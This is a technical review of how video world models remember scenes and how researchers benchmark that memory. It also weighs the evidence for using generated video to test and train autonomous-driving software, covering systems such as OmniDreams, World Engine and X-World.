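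The score also measures only shape. A new mural on a wall in the right place barely changes the point cloud, so a model could repaint a whole street and keep a high score. Yet the benchmark's example of bad memory is a SANA-WM video in which an alley came back with different murals and shopfronts. Its example of good memory is Matrix-Game 3.0 in the same alley.

The score may also favour models that don't go where the player sends them. The four models whose memory declined least are all among the five that followed commands least accurately in short rollouts. If the camera hardly moves, little goes out of view, so the model has little to remember. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fifth of those models, Yume 1.5, lost over half its memory score. Genie 3 also loses action points for turning the camera when the player asks for a sideways step, a fault that the memory routes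 rarely trigger.

The memory score is also coarse at its upper end. It reached its ceiling in 20.2% of first-person cases, and there the method cannot distinguish a perfect return from one with small errors. Blurred or distorted frames presumably make depth estimates worse, so ordinary drift may lower the score in long rollouts.

In third-person videos, the benchmark uses a vision-language model to rate whether the player's character stays the same. The model's ratings came within one point of an expert's, on a ten-point scale, in 88.3% of comparisons. The benchmark's developers report no such check for the scene scores in the table. Most of them work at Alibaba, which makes Happy Oyster, but that model ranked fifth for memory in the long rollouts.

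Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, deal directly with the problem of cameras that hardly move. They compare each return with two controls from the same video. One is a pair of frames equally far apart in time but from different places, and the other is a pair only moments apart. Their main score is

(return similarity − different-place similarity) / (short-gap similarity − different-place similarity)

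If the similarities were 0.8 for the return, 0.6 for the different places and 0.9 for the short gap, the score would be (0.8 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6), or 0.67. In a nearly frozen video, the first two similarities might be 0.95 and 0.94, so almost no gain could be credited to memory. The calibration reduced the score's correlation with the amount of motion from 0.207 to 0.072. The score's correlation with people's judgements of consistency was 0.547, which is useful for comparing groups of videos but weak for judging a single one.

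Matrix-Game 3.0 came third of seven models on this benchmark. This fits its strong result in WorldRoamBench's short rollouts but not its collapse in the long ones. Gu and colleagues' team at Alibaba also built the winner, DreamX-World-Memo.

A third approach gives every model the same history. For *SceneMemBench*, Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recorded 600 camera routes through 33 scenes in Unreal Engine. In one type of route, the camera turns through a full circle. The model receives the recording of the first 270 degrees and generates the last 90, which should end on the opening view. Si and colleagues tested six open models this way. They also ran 60 complete rollouts with eight models, including Genie 3, and found that a model's strengths could look very different in the two tests. A poor return to an earlier view in a complete rollout may therefore reflect errors that built up before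 memory was tested.

Their benchmark also tests views the camera has not had before, by moving it from one point to another and then turning it to face where it came from. Copying an old frame doesn't help, because the model has to work out how the same buildings look from the other side. This was generally harder than returning to a view already seen. All the recorded scenes are static, so the results don't cover objects that move or change.

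### Three ways to remember a place

The most direct remedy is a longer context window. The first LingBot-World relied on this, and its developers trained it on progressively longer videos so that it would learn to use the history. Long contexts require a lot of computation. With GAIA-2's compression, one minute of video from one camera would occupy about 79,000 tokens, and the network would have to process all of them in every denoising step. In LingBot-World-Infinity, Gao and colleagues point out that memory requires more computation as a session gets longer, while the computing budget is fixed. Their system therefore keeps only the parts of the history that seem most useful for the next frames.

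These models typically lose a scene abruptly, once it leaves the window of past frames they generate from, as DIAMOND's *Counter-Strike* model does when a player faces a wall. The first LingBot-World scored 57.8 for memory in short rollouts and 26.3 in long ones. A running summary of fixed size, like EDELINE's, avoids the growing computation of a longer window, but it must fit each new scene into the same space as all the earlier ones.

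A second remedy stores old frames outside the window and fetches the relevant ones. WorldMem and Context-as-Memory do this by comparing fields of view, according to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025). Matrix-Game 3.0 uses the same principle, and Wang and colleagues describe how its memory works:

1. The program records the camera's position and direction for every stored frame.
2. For each new view, it calculates what fraction of the space in view was also in view in each old frame, and picks the frame with the largest overlap.
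3. The network receives five latents from memory and four from the most recent video, and generates ten new ones. All 19 exchange information through the same attention layers.
4. The network also receives the difference in camera angle and each old frame's original place in the sequence, so that it can redraw the scene from the new position and tell distant memories from recent ones.

In a rollout, the stored frames are ones the model generated, and they contain errors. The developers therefore collected the model's prediction errors during training and added them to the memory frames, so that it learned to use imperfect memories. They had first tried feeding memory through a separate branch of the network, but training converged slowly and the gains were small.

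The method's search time grows with the session, and it can also fetch the wrong frames. It measures the overlap between two fields of view but ignores walls, so it may fetch a frame from the next room that shows nothing useful. It also relies on the recorded camera position, so if the generated camera has moved further than the records indicate, it fetches memories of the wrong place. Matrix-Game 3.0 keeps places consistent on return visits in its developers' example videos, but it had the steepest decline of all the models in WorldRoamBench. *Memory Tax* (2026) tested several kinds of memory for world models and suggests that the losses they introduce may offset their benefits.

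The third remedy builds an explicit 3D scene. *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, describes a system in which the diffusion model predicts the depth of each pixel along with its colour. A program uses the depth to place the pixels in a 3D map, which guides the generation of each new view and persists however long the viewer has been away. VMem, a lighter version, divides the surfaces seen so far into small patches, uses them to find the old frames geometrically closest to the new view, and gives those frames to the generator.

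Such a map needs accurate depth. If the model estimates a wall 20 metres away with an error of 5%, the map puts the wall a metre out of place, and the model has to reconcile the two positions in later views. The map also grows with the area explored. Lyra 2.0 estimates geometry for each frame and uses it to fetch old frames and match them to the new view. In WorldRoamBench, it lost 27% of its memory score, compared with 59% for Matrix-Game 3.0 and 51% for HY-World 1.5, which also fetches old frames. These results are consistent with geometry helping, but the three models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't establish that geometry caused the difference.

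Stored frames and 3D maps can both bring back a scene as it was before it changed, and making them more accurate would not fix this. Li and colleagues, in *From Pixels to States*, give the example of a player whose attack demolishes a building. When the player leaves and comes back, the memory restores the building intact. The Spatia system leaves moving objects out of its memory, but that does not help when the scenery itself changes.

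### Things that change while nobody looks

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) introduces STEVO-Bench, a benchmark that starts a process such as ice melting or water pouring into a glass, then interrupts the view by turning the camera away, blocking the scene with an object or turning off the light. It checks whether the process has continued, whether the result is physically plausible and whether the rest of the scene is intact. The paper concludes that current models have trouble separating what happens from what is visible. *LiveWorld* (2026) describes the usual outcome as a frozen snapshot, in which the unseen region stays in its last visible state.

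These tests are difficult to score. STEVO-Bench and two similar benchmarks use a vision-language model to judge whether the object looks natural when it reappears. *World Observer* (2026) argues that this cannot establish where the object should be. A car that passes behind a building at 10 metres per second for three seconds should emerge 30 metres further on, but a video that puts it at 15 metres looks just as natural.

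Several systems try to update their memory of the scene instead of only storing it. LiveWorld uses one component to advance the unseen parts of the scene and another to draw the visible part. In *WorldCraft* (2026), a user can move an object along a set path while the camera faces elsewhere. The stored frames still show the old position, so the program continues the path, filters the outdated position out of the memory, and keeps the rest as a guide to appearance. This works because the user has specified the path. No one specifies a pedestrian's next steps, and a model that invents them may produce a plausible but wrong result.

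World Observer generates a panoramic video together with the player's view, so that events behind the player continue in the panorama. Generating every direction takes more computation, and a panorama cannot show what is behind a wall.

Driving simulators need both abilities, since roads stay in place and traffic does not. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) anchors its video to a real location and keeps a separate record of each vehicle's appearance, so that a car should look the same after it passes behind a lorry. The program adds a record when a vehicle first appears and never overwrites it, so errors in later generated video cannot corrupt it. But the record also stays the same when the vehicle really changes, so a car dented in a simulated collision could reappear undamaged.

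### Whether a game needs an explicit state

Some changes never show on screen. Suppose a boss in a game has 100 points of health and each blow removes 12. The ninth blow kills it but looks like the others until it lands. A model that works only from video has to count the blows, which it cannot do if the first ones have left its context. Li and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that an interactive game world needs to keep a state separate from the video, as a conventional game engine does. They add that some changes are irreversible and others happen off screen, as when a boss leaves the view and returns in its second form.

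A developer can also read, check and correct an explicit state.

The alternative is to let the model learn its own compact state, as the Dreamer agents do. Developers can then train on ordinary video, without access to a game's internal values, and can model worlds whose variables nobody could list, such as a city street. A learned state could in principle count blows, but training on pixels rewards counting only in the few moments when the count decides the outcome, and only if the training clip includes the earlier blows. Li and colleagues judge learned states hard to interpret and unreliable for changes with invisible causes.

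Genie 3 runs without a game engine and leads WorldRoamBench, which gives the learned approach some support, though Google has not disclosed how the model remembers. The benchmark involves walking away and coming back, with no health, damage or score to track, so the result is better evidence that a model can learn how places look than that it can learn a game's rules.

The explicit approach lacks evidence. It needs recordings that include the game's internal values, which are scarce, and a list of numbers only partially describes continuous motion. When Li and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2026, researchers had used explicit game states mainly as training labels and for evaluation. The closest attempt, AnimeGamer, predicts a character's stamina and other attributes at every step, but those values do not directly control the pictures. A developer could test the approach directly with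 Li and colleagues' recordings of *Black Myth: Wukong* by training two copies of the same model, giving the health and stamina values to only one, and counting how often each correctly shows whether a blow kills.

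## Testing and training driving software inside generated video

Li and colleagues argue that a game model should keep its state separate from its video, and some driving simulators already work this way. OmniDreams runs inside AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA that stores the position and heading of every vehicle as numbers. AlpaSim uses separate programs for driving, traffic, physics and camera images, and OmniDreams supplies only the images. In most of NVIDIA's tests, the driving program is Alpamayo, the company's own model, which plans a path from the camera images.

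### One step of a closed-loop test

A session starts from a real frame for each camera and a map of the surroundings. With four cameras, it then repeats a cycle that *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes:

1. Alpamayo receives the latest images and plans a path.
2. The traffic program supplies paths for the other road users, while the physics program works out how the ego vehicle will actually move.
3. AlpaSim commits to all these paths for the next 16 frames, which cover 0.53 seconds, and calculates where everything will be in each frame.
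4. A drawing program turns the positions and the map into a simple diagram for each camera, with lines for lanes and shaded boxes for vehicles.
5. OmniDreams generates realistic frames that match the diagrams. It also uses its own recent frames and a text description of the weather and light.
6. AlpaSim gives each frame to Alpamayo at the moment when a real camera would have captured it.

As with GAIA-2, generating frames in groups delays control. Alpamayo receives each image on time but can't act on it until the next group, up to 0.53 seconds later. It revises its plan ten times a second in NVIDIA's usual tests, but only about twice a second here. This delay could make driving software perform worse in simulated emergencies than it would on a road.

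NVIDIA also considered running the driving and traffic programs through the half second first, without new images, and generating the frames afterwards with the video model. This requires driving software that can work with images that lag behind the car's position, which production systems often can do but research models usually can't.

### Who decides what other road users do

In this arrangement, OmniDreams draws the traffic but doesn't control it. A box sets a pedestrian's position, and the video model adds the leg movement. OmniDreams therefore can't save faulty software from a crash by making an oncoming car swerve, as GAIA-2 may have done in one of Wayve's examples. AlpaSim can also detect collisions from the stored positions, so nobody has to judge them from the video.

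The video can still disagree with the stored positions. Suppose the car ahead is 12 metres away in AlpaSim's records but appears 15 metres away in the video. The driving software brakes too late and AlpaSim records a collision, although the video model caused it.

NVIDIA also trained a variant that generates the motion of some objects itself. When the developers edited an unusual animal into the first frame, the diagrams contained no box for it, so the model received contradictory inputs. They therefore trained the variant with the boxes of moving objects removed at random, and it learned to continue an object's motion from the pictures alone. An inserted animal then moves plausibly, but AlpaSim has no record of its position and can't detect whether the car hits it.

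*World Engine* (2026) describes the opposite division of work, in which a diffusion model generates the paths of surrounding vehicles and a 3D reconstruction of a real scene supplies the images. Engineers can give a vehicle a destination or steer the generated paths towards a near-collision. Some vehicles can instead replay their recorded paths or follow fixed rules.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced a model in February 2026 that lets engineers set the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words and leave the details to the model.

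| System | What decides where other road users go | What draws the images |
|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim with OmniDreams | recordings or a traffic program | video model |
| DriveArena | traffic program | video model |
| World Engine | diffusion model, recordings or fixed rules | 3D reconstruction |
| GAIA-2 and the Waymo World Model | the engineer's layout, or the video model where the layout leaves it open | video model |

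DriveArena, a research platform from 2024, was an early system of this kind. Oefinger and colleagues mention it when they warn that developers are coming to rely on test results from generated worlds faster than anyone is working out when to trust them.

### Comparing OmniDreams with a reconstruction

Before OmniDreams, AlpaSim got its images from NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives as 3D scenes. Each scene is made of many small, semi-transparent coloured blobs that can be drawn from any viewpoint. Images drawn from near the recorded path closely match the original video. Further away, the images have to include surfaces that no camera captured, and they develop blur, ghosting and gaps.

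NVIDIA tested the same four driving policies with each source of images and left the traffic, physics and starting positions unchanged. The test used 501 recorded scenes, with 20 seconds of driving in each. Three of the policies were versions of Alpamayo 1.5 that received images from four cameras, two cameras or one. NVIDIA made the fourth by retraining OmniDreams to plan a path instead of generating video. The main score counted collisions and departures from the road, but only while the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path.

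Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order. The policy made from OmniDreams had the fewest incidents, followed by Alpamayo with four cameras, then two, then one. NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is a "faithful proxy of the real world" for comparing driving policies.

This conclusion combines two claims, that NuRec resembles reality near the recorded path and that OmniDreams agrees with NuRec, but the test measured only the second. It did not include road results for the four policies, so it can't show whether either simulator's ranking would hold in real driving. Both simulators also used the same traffic and physics programs, so unrealistic traffic would affect both sets of results and the rankings could still agree.

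The agreement is also less surprising than it looks, because three of the four policies differ only in their number of cameras, and more cameras should help. A simulator that ranked those three as expected and placed the fourth at random would reproduce the whole ranking one time in four, compared with one time in 24 if it ordered all four at random.

That fourth policy began as a copy of the network that generates the test images, so OmniDreams' images may suit it better than real ones, even though NVIDIA excluded the scenes on which it had trained. This can't explain its whole lead, since it also came first with NuRec's images. In a separate test on 574 scenes with ten plans a second, it collided in 4.2% of cases, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, which has five times as many parameters. Most of that difference came from collisions at the rear of the car (3.0% compared with 5.3%). The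 frontal collision rates were 0.9% and 1.0%, a difference of about one scene if each scene counts once.

The 4-metre rule limits the result to ordinary driving. Four metres is slightly more than the width of a US lane, so the score can include a small swerve or a move into the next lane, but not a turn down a different street. NVIDIA uses the rule because NuRec simulates reality well only near the recording, but a generative simulator is most useful farther away.

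NVIDIA examined those places with a different measure, FVD. It took the paths the cars had driven in both simulators, replayed each one through OmniDreams and NuRec, and grouped the videos by their average distance from the recorded path. Near that path, the two had similar FVDs. Further away, NuRec's FVD got worse quickly, while OmniDreams' stayed much more stable.

This is good evidence that OmniDreams keeps producing realistic pictures where a reconstruction breaks down, but weaker evidence that the pictures are correct. FVD compares them with recorded driving video. Even a perfect simulator's output would differ more from that video as the car left its lane, because the view from a verge is different, and a model that generated an ordinary road wherever the car went could score well. NuRec's failures are also easier to see. An engineer who finds a gap in the image knows to discard the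 test, but has no such sign when a plausible street is missing a junction.

OmniDreams also needs much more computation. On one GB300 processor, generating 0.53 seconds of four-camera video takes 1.29 seconds, so a 20-second test takes about 48 seconds, and all 501 scenes would take nearly seven hours per policy. With 16 processors, generation runs faster than real time. NuRec needs little computation to draw its images, but someone first has to record each scene with several synchronised cameras and fit a reconstruction to it. OmniDreams needs only a starting frame and a map with the positions of the road users.

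### Combining generation and reconstruction

Because the two methods have different weaknesses, several developers now combine them. NVIDIA trained another version of OmniDreams to repair NuRec's images. This version starts from the damaged image rather than from random noise and moves it towards a clean one, which preserves the layout of the real place.

XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, uses reconstructions to guide video generation. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a group of models that generate video for seven cameras. Some of these models also receive images of a reconstructed location without its traffic. The developers wanted them to take the buildings and road surface from the reconstruction but the car's movement from its commands, so they created about a million training examples in which the reconstructed images came from a different path than the real video. The reconstruction keeps a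 particular street recognisable while the engineer changes the traffic. Anything outside the reconstruction still comes from the model's general training, and the developers report that the model can fail to recover a scene after a long occlusion or a long drive.

*ZYT-World* (2026) uses a similar method to make a place look the same on a second visit. Another driving model proposed a safe alternative path through each recorded scene, and a reconstruction of the scene was rendered along that path. This produced nearly a million pairs of views, with each pair showing the same place. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also describes a model that can use images of a reconstructed scene to guide long videos.

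### What the newer systems have measured

ZYT-World is meant to generate the images that driving software would receive from the cameras on its developers' production cars. Four of these are fisheye cameras with a field of view over 180 degrees, and three are ordinary ones. If the simulated cameras differ from the real ones, the mismatch itself may cause the software to misread a scene. The system generates all seven views together, at 4 frames per second on two processors.

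Its developers state that their measurements are open-loop and can't replace a closed-loop test of a policy. They ran an object detector on generated video and on the matching real video, then scored how well the detections agreed. The slow version, with 40 denoising steps, scored 0.712, and the fast version, with one step, scored 0.581. In a closed-loop test, driving software could therefore miss objects in the fast version that it would have noticed on the road.

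XPeng's evidence is closer to what a tester would want to know. Its developers took real cases in which the driving software had failed and let the software drive through a generated version of each scene, starting early enough before the failure for it to react. Reviewers then judged whether it made the same mistake. X-World 1.6 reproduced the mistake more faithfully than version 1.0 in 19% of cases, similarly in 77.4% and less faithfully in 3.6%. However, these figures only compare two versions of the simulator, and a case could count as similar if neither version reproduced the mistake. The developers don't give the share of mistakes that either version reproduced.

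They also compared the paths the software planned from generated video with those it planned from the corresponding real video. The average distance between the endpoints was 20.9% smaller for version 1.6 than for version 1.0. This comparison directly tests whether the software treats generated images like real ones, but without the actual distances, a reader can't tell whether the remaining error is 30 centimetres or 3 metres.

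Xiaomi's model generates one to seven camera views, and the company uses it to test its own driving software in closed loop. To try to cover actions missing from recordings of human driving, Xiaomi altered the behaviour of cars in the CARLA driving simulator to create collisions and departures from the road, and added videos of hazards from other video generators. This approach is plausible, but the model can inherit errors from the simulator or the other generators. The evidence for the crashes it generates consists of selected examples, such as a video in which the car gradually approaches the one ahead and hits it.

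On nuScenes, Xiaomi's single-camera long videos had an FVD of 125.74 (lower is better), which Xiaomi describes as the best among models that generate video step by step. Its table omits HorizonDrive, which scored 92.99 in its own developers' test. Self Forcing, Self-Forcing++ and LongLive each have the same score in both tables, so the test conditions were probably the same and HorizonDrive was probably better.

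Waymo's announcement of its world model contains videos but no measurements. The model builds on Genie 3, which was trained on a large and varied collection of video, and Waymo trained it further for driving. It also generates data for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. In some examples, Waymo's driving software encounters an elephant, a tornado or a flooded street, and in others it takes a different route from the recorded one. Engineers can use the model to test whether the software could safely have kept going in a situation where it gave way. The result depends on whether the other driver's generated reaction is realistic, which the videos don't establish.

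### From generated training to real roads

Driving software can also learn inside a simulator, as DIAMOND's agents learn inside their world models. RoXDrive, a published research project, is an example cited by X-World 1.6's developers. The video model stays fixed while the driving policy drives through generated scenes and receives rewards for safety, progress, comfort and staying in the centre of the lane.

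The Atari results are a reason for caution. A *Pong* agent trained entirely inside a frozen copy of DIAMOND's world model did far worse in the real game than an agent whose training alternated between the model and real play. A driving policy has less to learn from the simulator because it usually starts with a lot of recorded human driving, but it could still discover manoeuvres that earn rewards only because the video model simulates them wrongly.

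XPeng has trained its own driving software with X-World 1.6. Its road testers noticed improvements, but the company published no road measurements, so it is unclear how large the improvements were or whether training in generated video caused them. Xiaomi also trained a policy in generated video and tested it on 1,000 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, so the test involved no real driving.

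Comma.ai, which sells driver-assistance equipment for ordinary cars, provides one of the clearest published cases of a policy that trained in generated video and then drove on real roads. In 2025, the company trained one policy inside a learned world model and another inside a simpler simulator that shifts recorded images to a new viewpoint, then used both in its driver-assistance system. This shows that training in generated video can produce software good enough for supervised driving, but some consequences of the software's mistakes stay hidden because a human driver takes over when necessary.

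World Engine reports both simulated and road results, but its training images come from reconstructions, not from a video model. It starts with a policy trained on recorded driving, runs that policy through the recordings in a simple simulator, and marks the scenes in which the policy would crash or leave the road. It then reconstructs those scenes, generates up to hundreds of variations in the traffic, and trains the policy on them. To limit what the policy learns from flaws in the simulator, World Engine keeps real recordings in the training mixture and penalises the policy for departing far from its original behaviour.

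The developers applied this method to a commercial system already trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. Collisions fell by up to 45.5% in a test of over 10,000 simulated scenarios. In a 200-kilometre road test, no one had to take over from the software.

The road test is too short to establish much about safety. Software that needed help once every 67 kilometres on average would still complete 200 kilometres without help about one time in twenty. By the estimate Wayve used, US drivers have a crash about once every 861,000 kilometres, more than 4,000 times the length of this test. The improvement in simulation was measured on far more cases, but its value depends on how well the simulator matches the road.

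### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose a way to decide how much weight such results deserve. Safety engineers' established methods for checking a simulator assume that people wrote its rules and can compare them with measured physics. A generative model learns its behaviour from data and can produce situations that nobody recorded, so it needs testing before it is used to test driving software. The proposed scheme has five levels, and a simulator must meet the requirements of each before reaching the next.

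| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays stable over time. |
| L1 | Different actions produce correspondingly different videos. |
| L2 | Responses match real behaviour under stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator detects and refuses anything outside them. |
| L3 | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure at or beyond those limits. |
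| L4 | Within those limits, results in the simulator correlate with results in reality. |

At L0 and L1, a simulator's test results have no value as safety evidence for driving software. L1 requires only that the generated car perform the commanded manoeuvre more often than chance. Vista passed despite failing to carry out two commands in three, so it is unsuitable for evaluating driving software. Oefinger and colleagues placed only Vista and Epona on the scale. Both reached L1, and a measurement of how long they follow commands provided partial evidence for L2.

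The published results for the other systems can be sorted in the same way:

| System | Main evidence | Levels it relates to |
|---|---|---|
| OmniDreams | picture scores; detectors find vehicles and lanes in the generated video; same ranking of four policies as NuRec | L0 and L1; the ranking resembles L4, with a simulator in place of the road |
| X-World 1.6 | consistency scores; reproduction of real failures compared with version 1.0 | L0; a partial step towards L4 |
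| Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0 | picture scores; accuracy in following a camera path | L0 and part of L1 |
| ZYT-World | picture scores; agreement of detected objects with real video | L0 and part of L1 |
| Waymo World Model | example videos | no measurements |

GAIA-3 belongs with Waymo's model for now, since Wayve says its simulated and real results match closely but gives no figures. The scheme covers simulators that generate their video, so it does not apply to World Engine. The evidence for L2 and L3 has not been published for any system in the table, so none qualifies for L4, even those with L4-type results.

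Evidence for L4 takes many miles of driving to collect because crashes are rare. Estimating a crash rate to within about 20% requires roughly 100 crashes. At one crash every 535,000 miles, that takes more than 50 million miles, and measuring a correlation requires crash rates for several versions of the software. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, so Waymo is better placed than most developers to collect this evidence. Others would have to use more frequent events, such as hard braking or disengagements, and show separately that these predict crashes. In robotics, where a failed attempt costs little, Oefinger and colleagues point to WorldGym, a generated test environment whose rankings of robot policies correlated with real results.

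Requiring these simulators to refuse unfamiliar situations also conflicts with the main reason for building them, which is to generate events that cars have not recorded, such as the elephant and the tornado. Waymo's answer is that Genie 3 was trained on far more than driving footage, so a scene can be new to its cars but familiar to the model. Experiments by Kang and colleagues give this some support, since their video models handled new combinations of familiar objects much better after training on more varied examples. Even so, a model could generate an elephant that looks and walks correctly but reacts wrongly to a braking car. A developer would have to show which situations are familiar to the model, and Oefinger and colleagues say that no general method for detecting this exists yet.

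They present their levels as an initial proposal and say that testing whether the five are sufficient, distinct and in the right order is still in progress. The order is debatable. If a simulator's test results agreed with road results for many different driving programs, a developer might reasonably use it to rank the next one, even without a method for determining what caused each failure.

### The case for using the simulators now

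Developers argue that the alternatives also have serious gaps. Road tests are expensive and rarely produce dangerous situations, most of which are unsafe to stage. Recorded video can't respond to a different action, and reconstructions can respond only near the recorded path. XPeng's developers also describe an everyday use that doesn't require safety certification. They recreate a known failure, find its cause and check whether a software change fixes it.

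This argument is strongest when engineers use the simulator to find faults. Suppose driving software fails in 30 of 1,000 generated scenes. Engineers examine all 30 and find that the video model caused 20. The other 10 reveal real faults without anyone having to discover them on a road, and the 20 false alarms only take up the engineers' time.

The 970 successes are harder to use. Some may have occurred because a generated driver was unusually considerate or a traffic light turned green conveniently, and engineers have little reason to examine a passed test. If another program controls the traffic and the video model only draws it, they can at least compare the video with the stored positions after every test. They have no such record if the video model also determines how other people behave.
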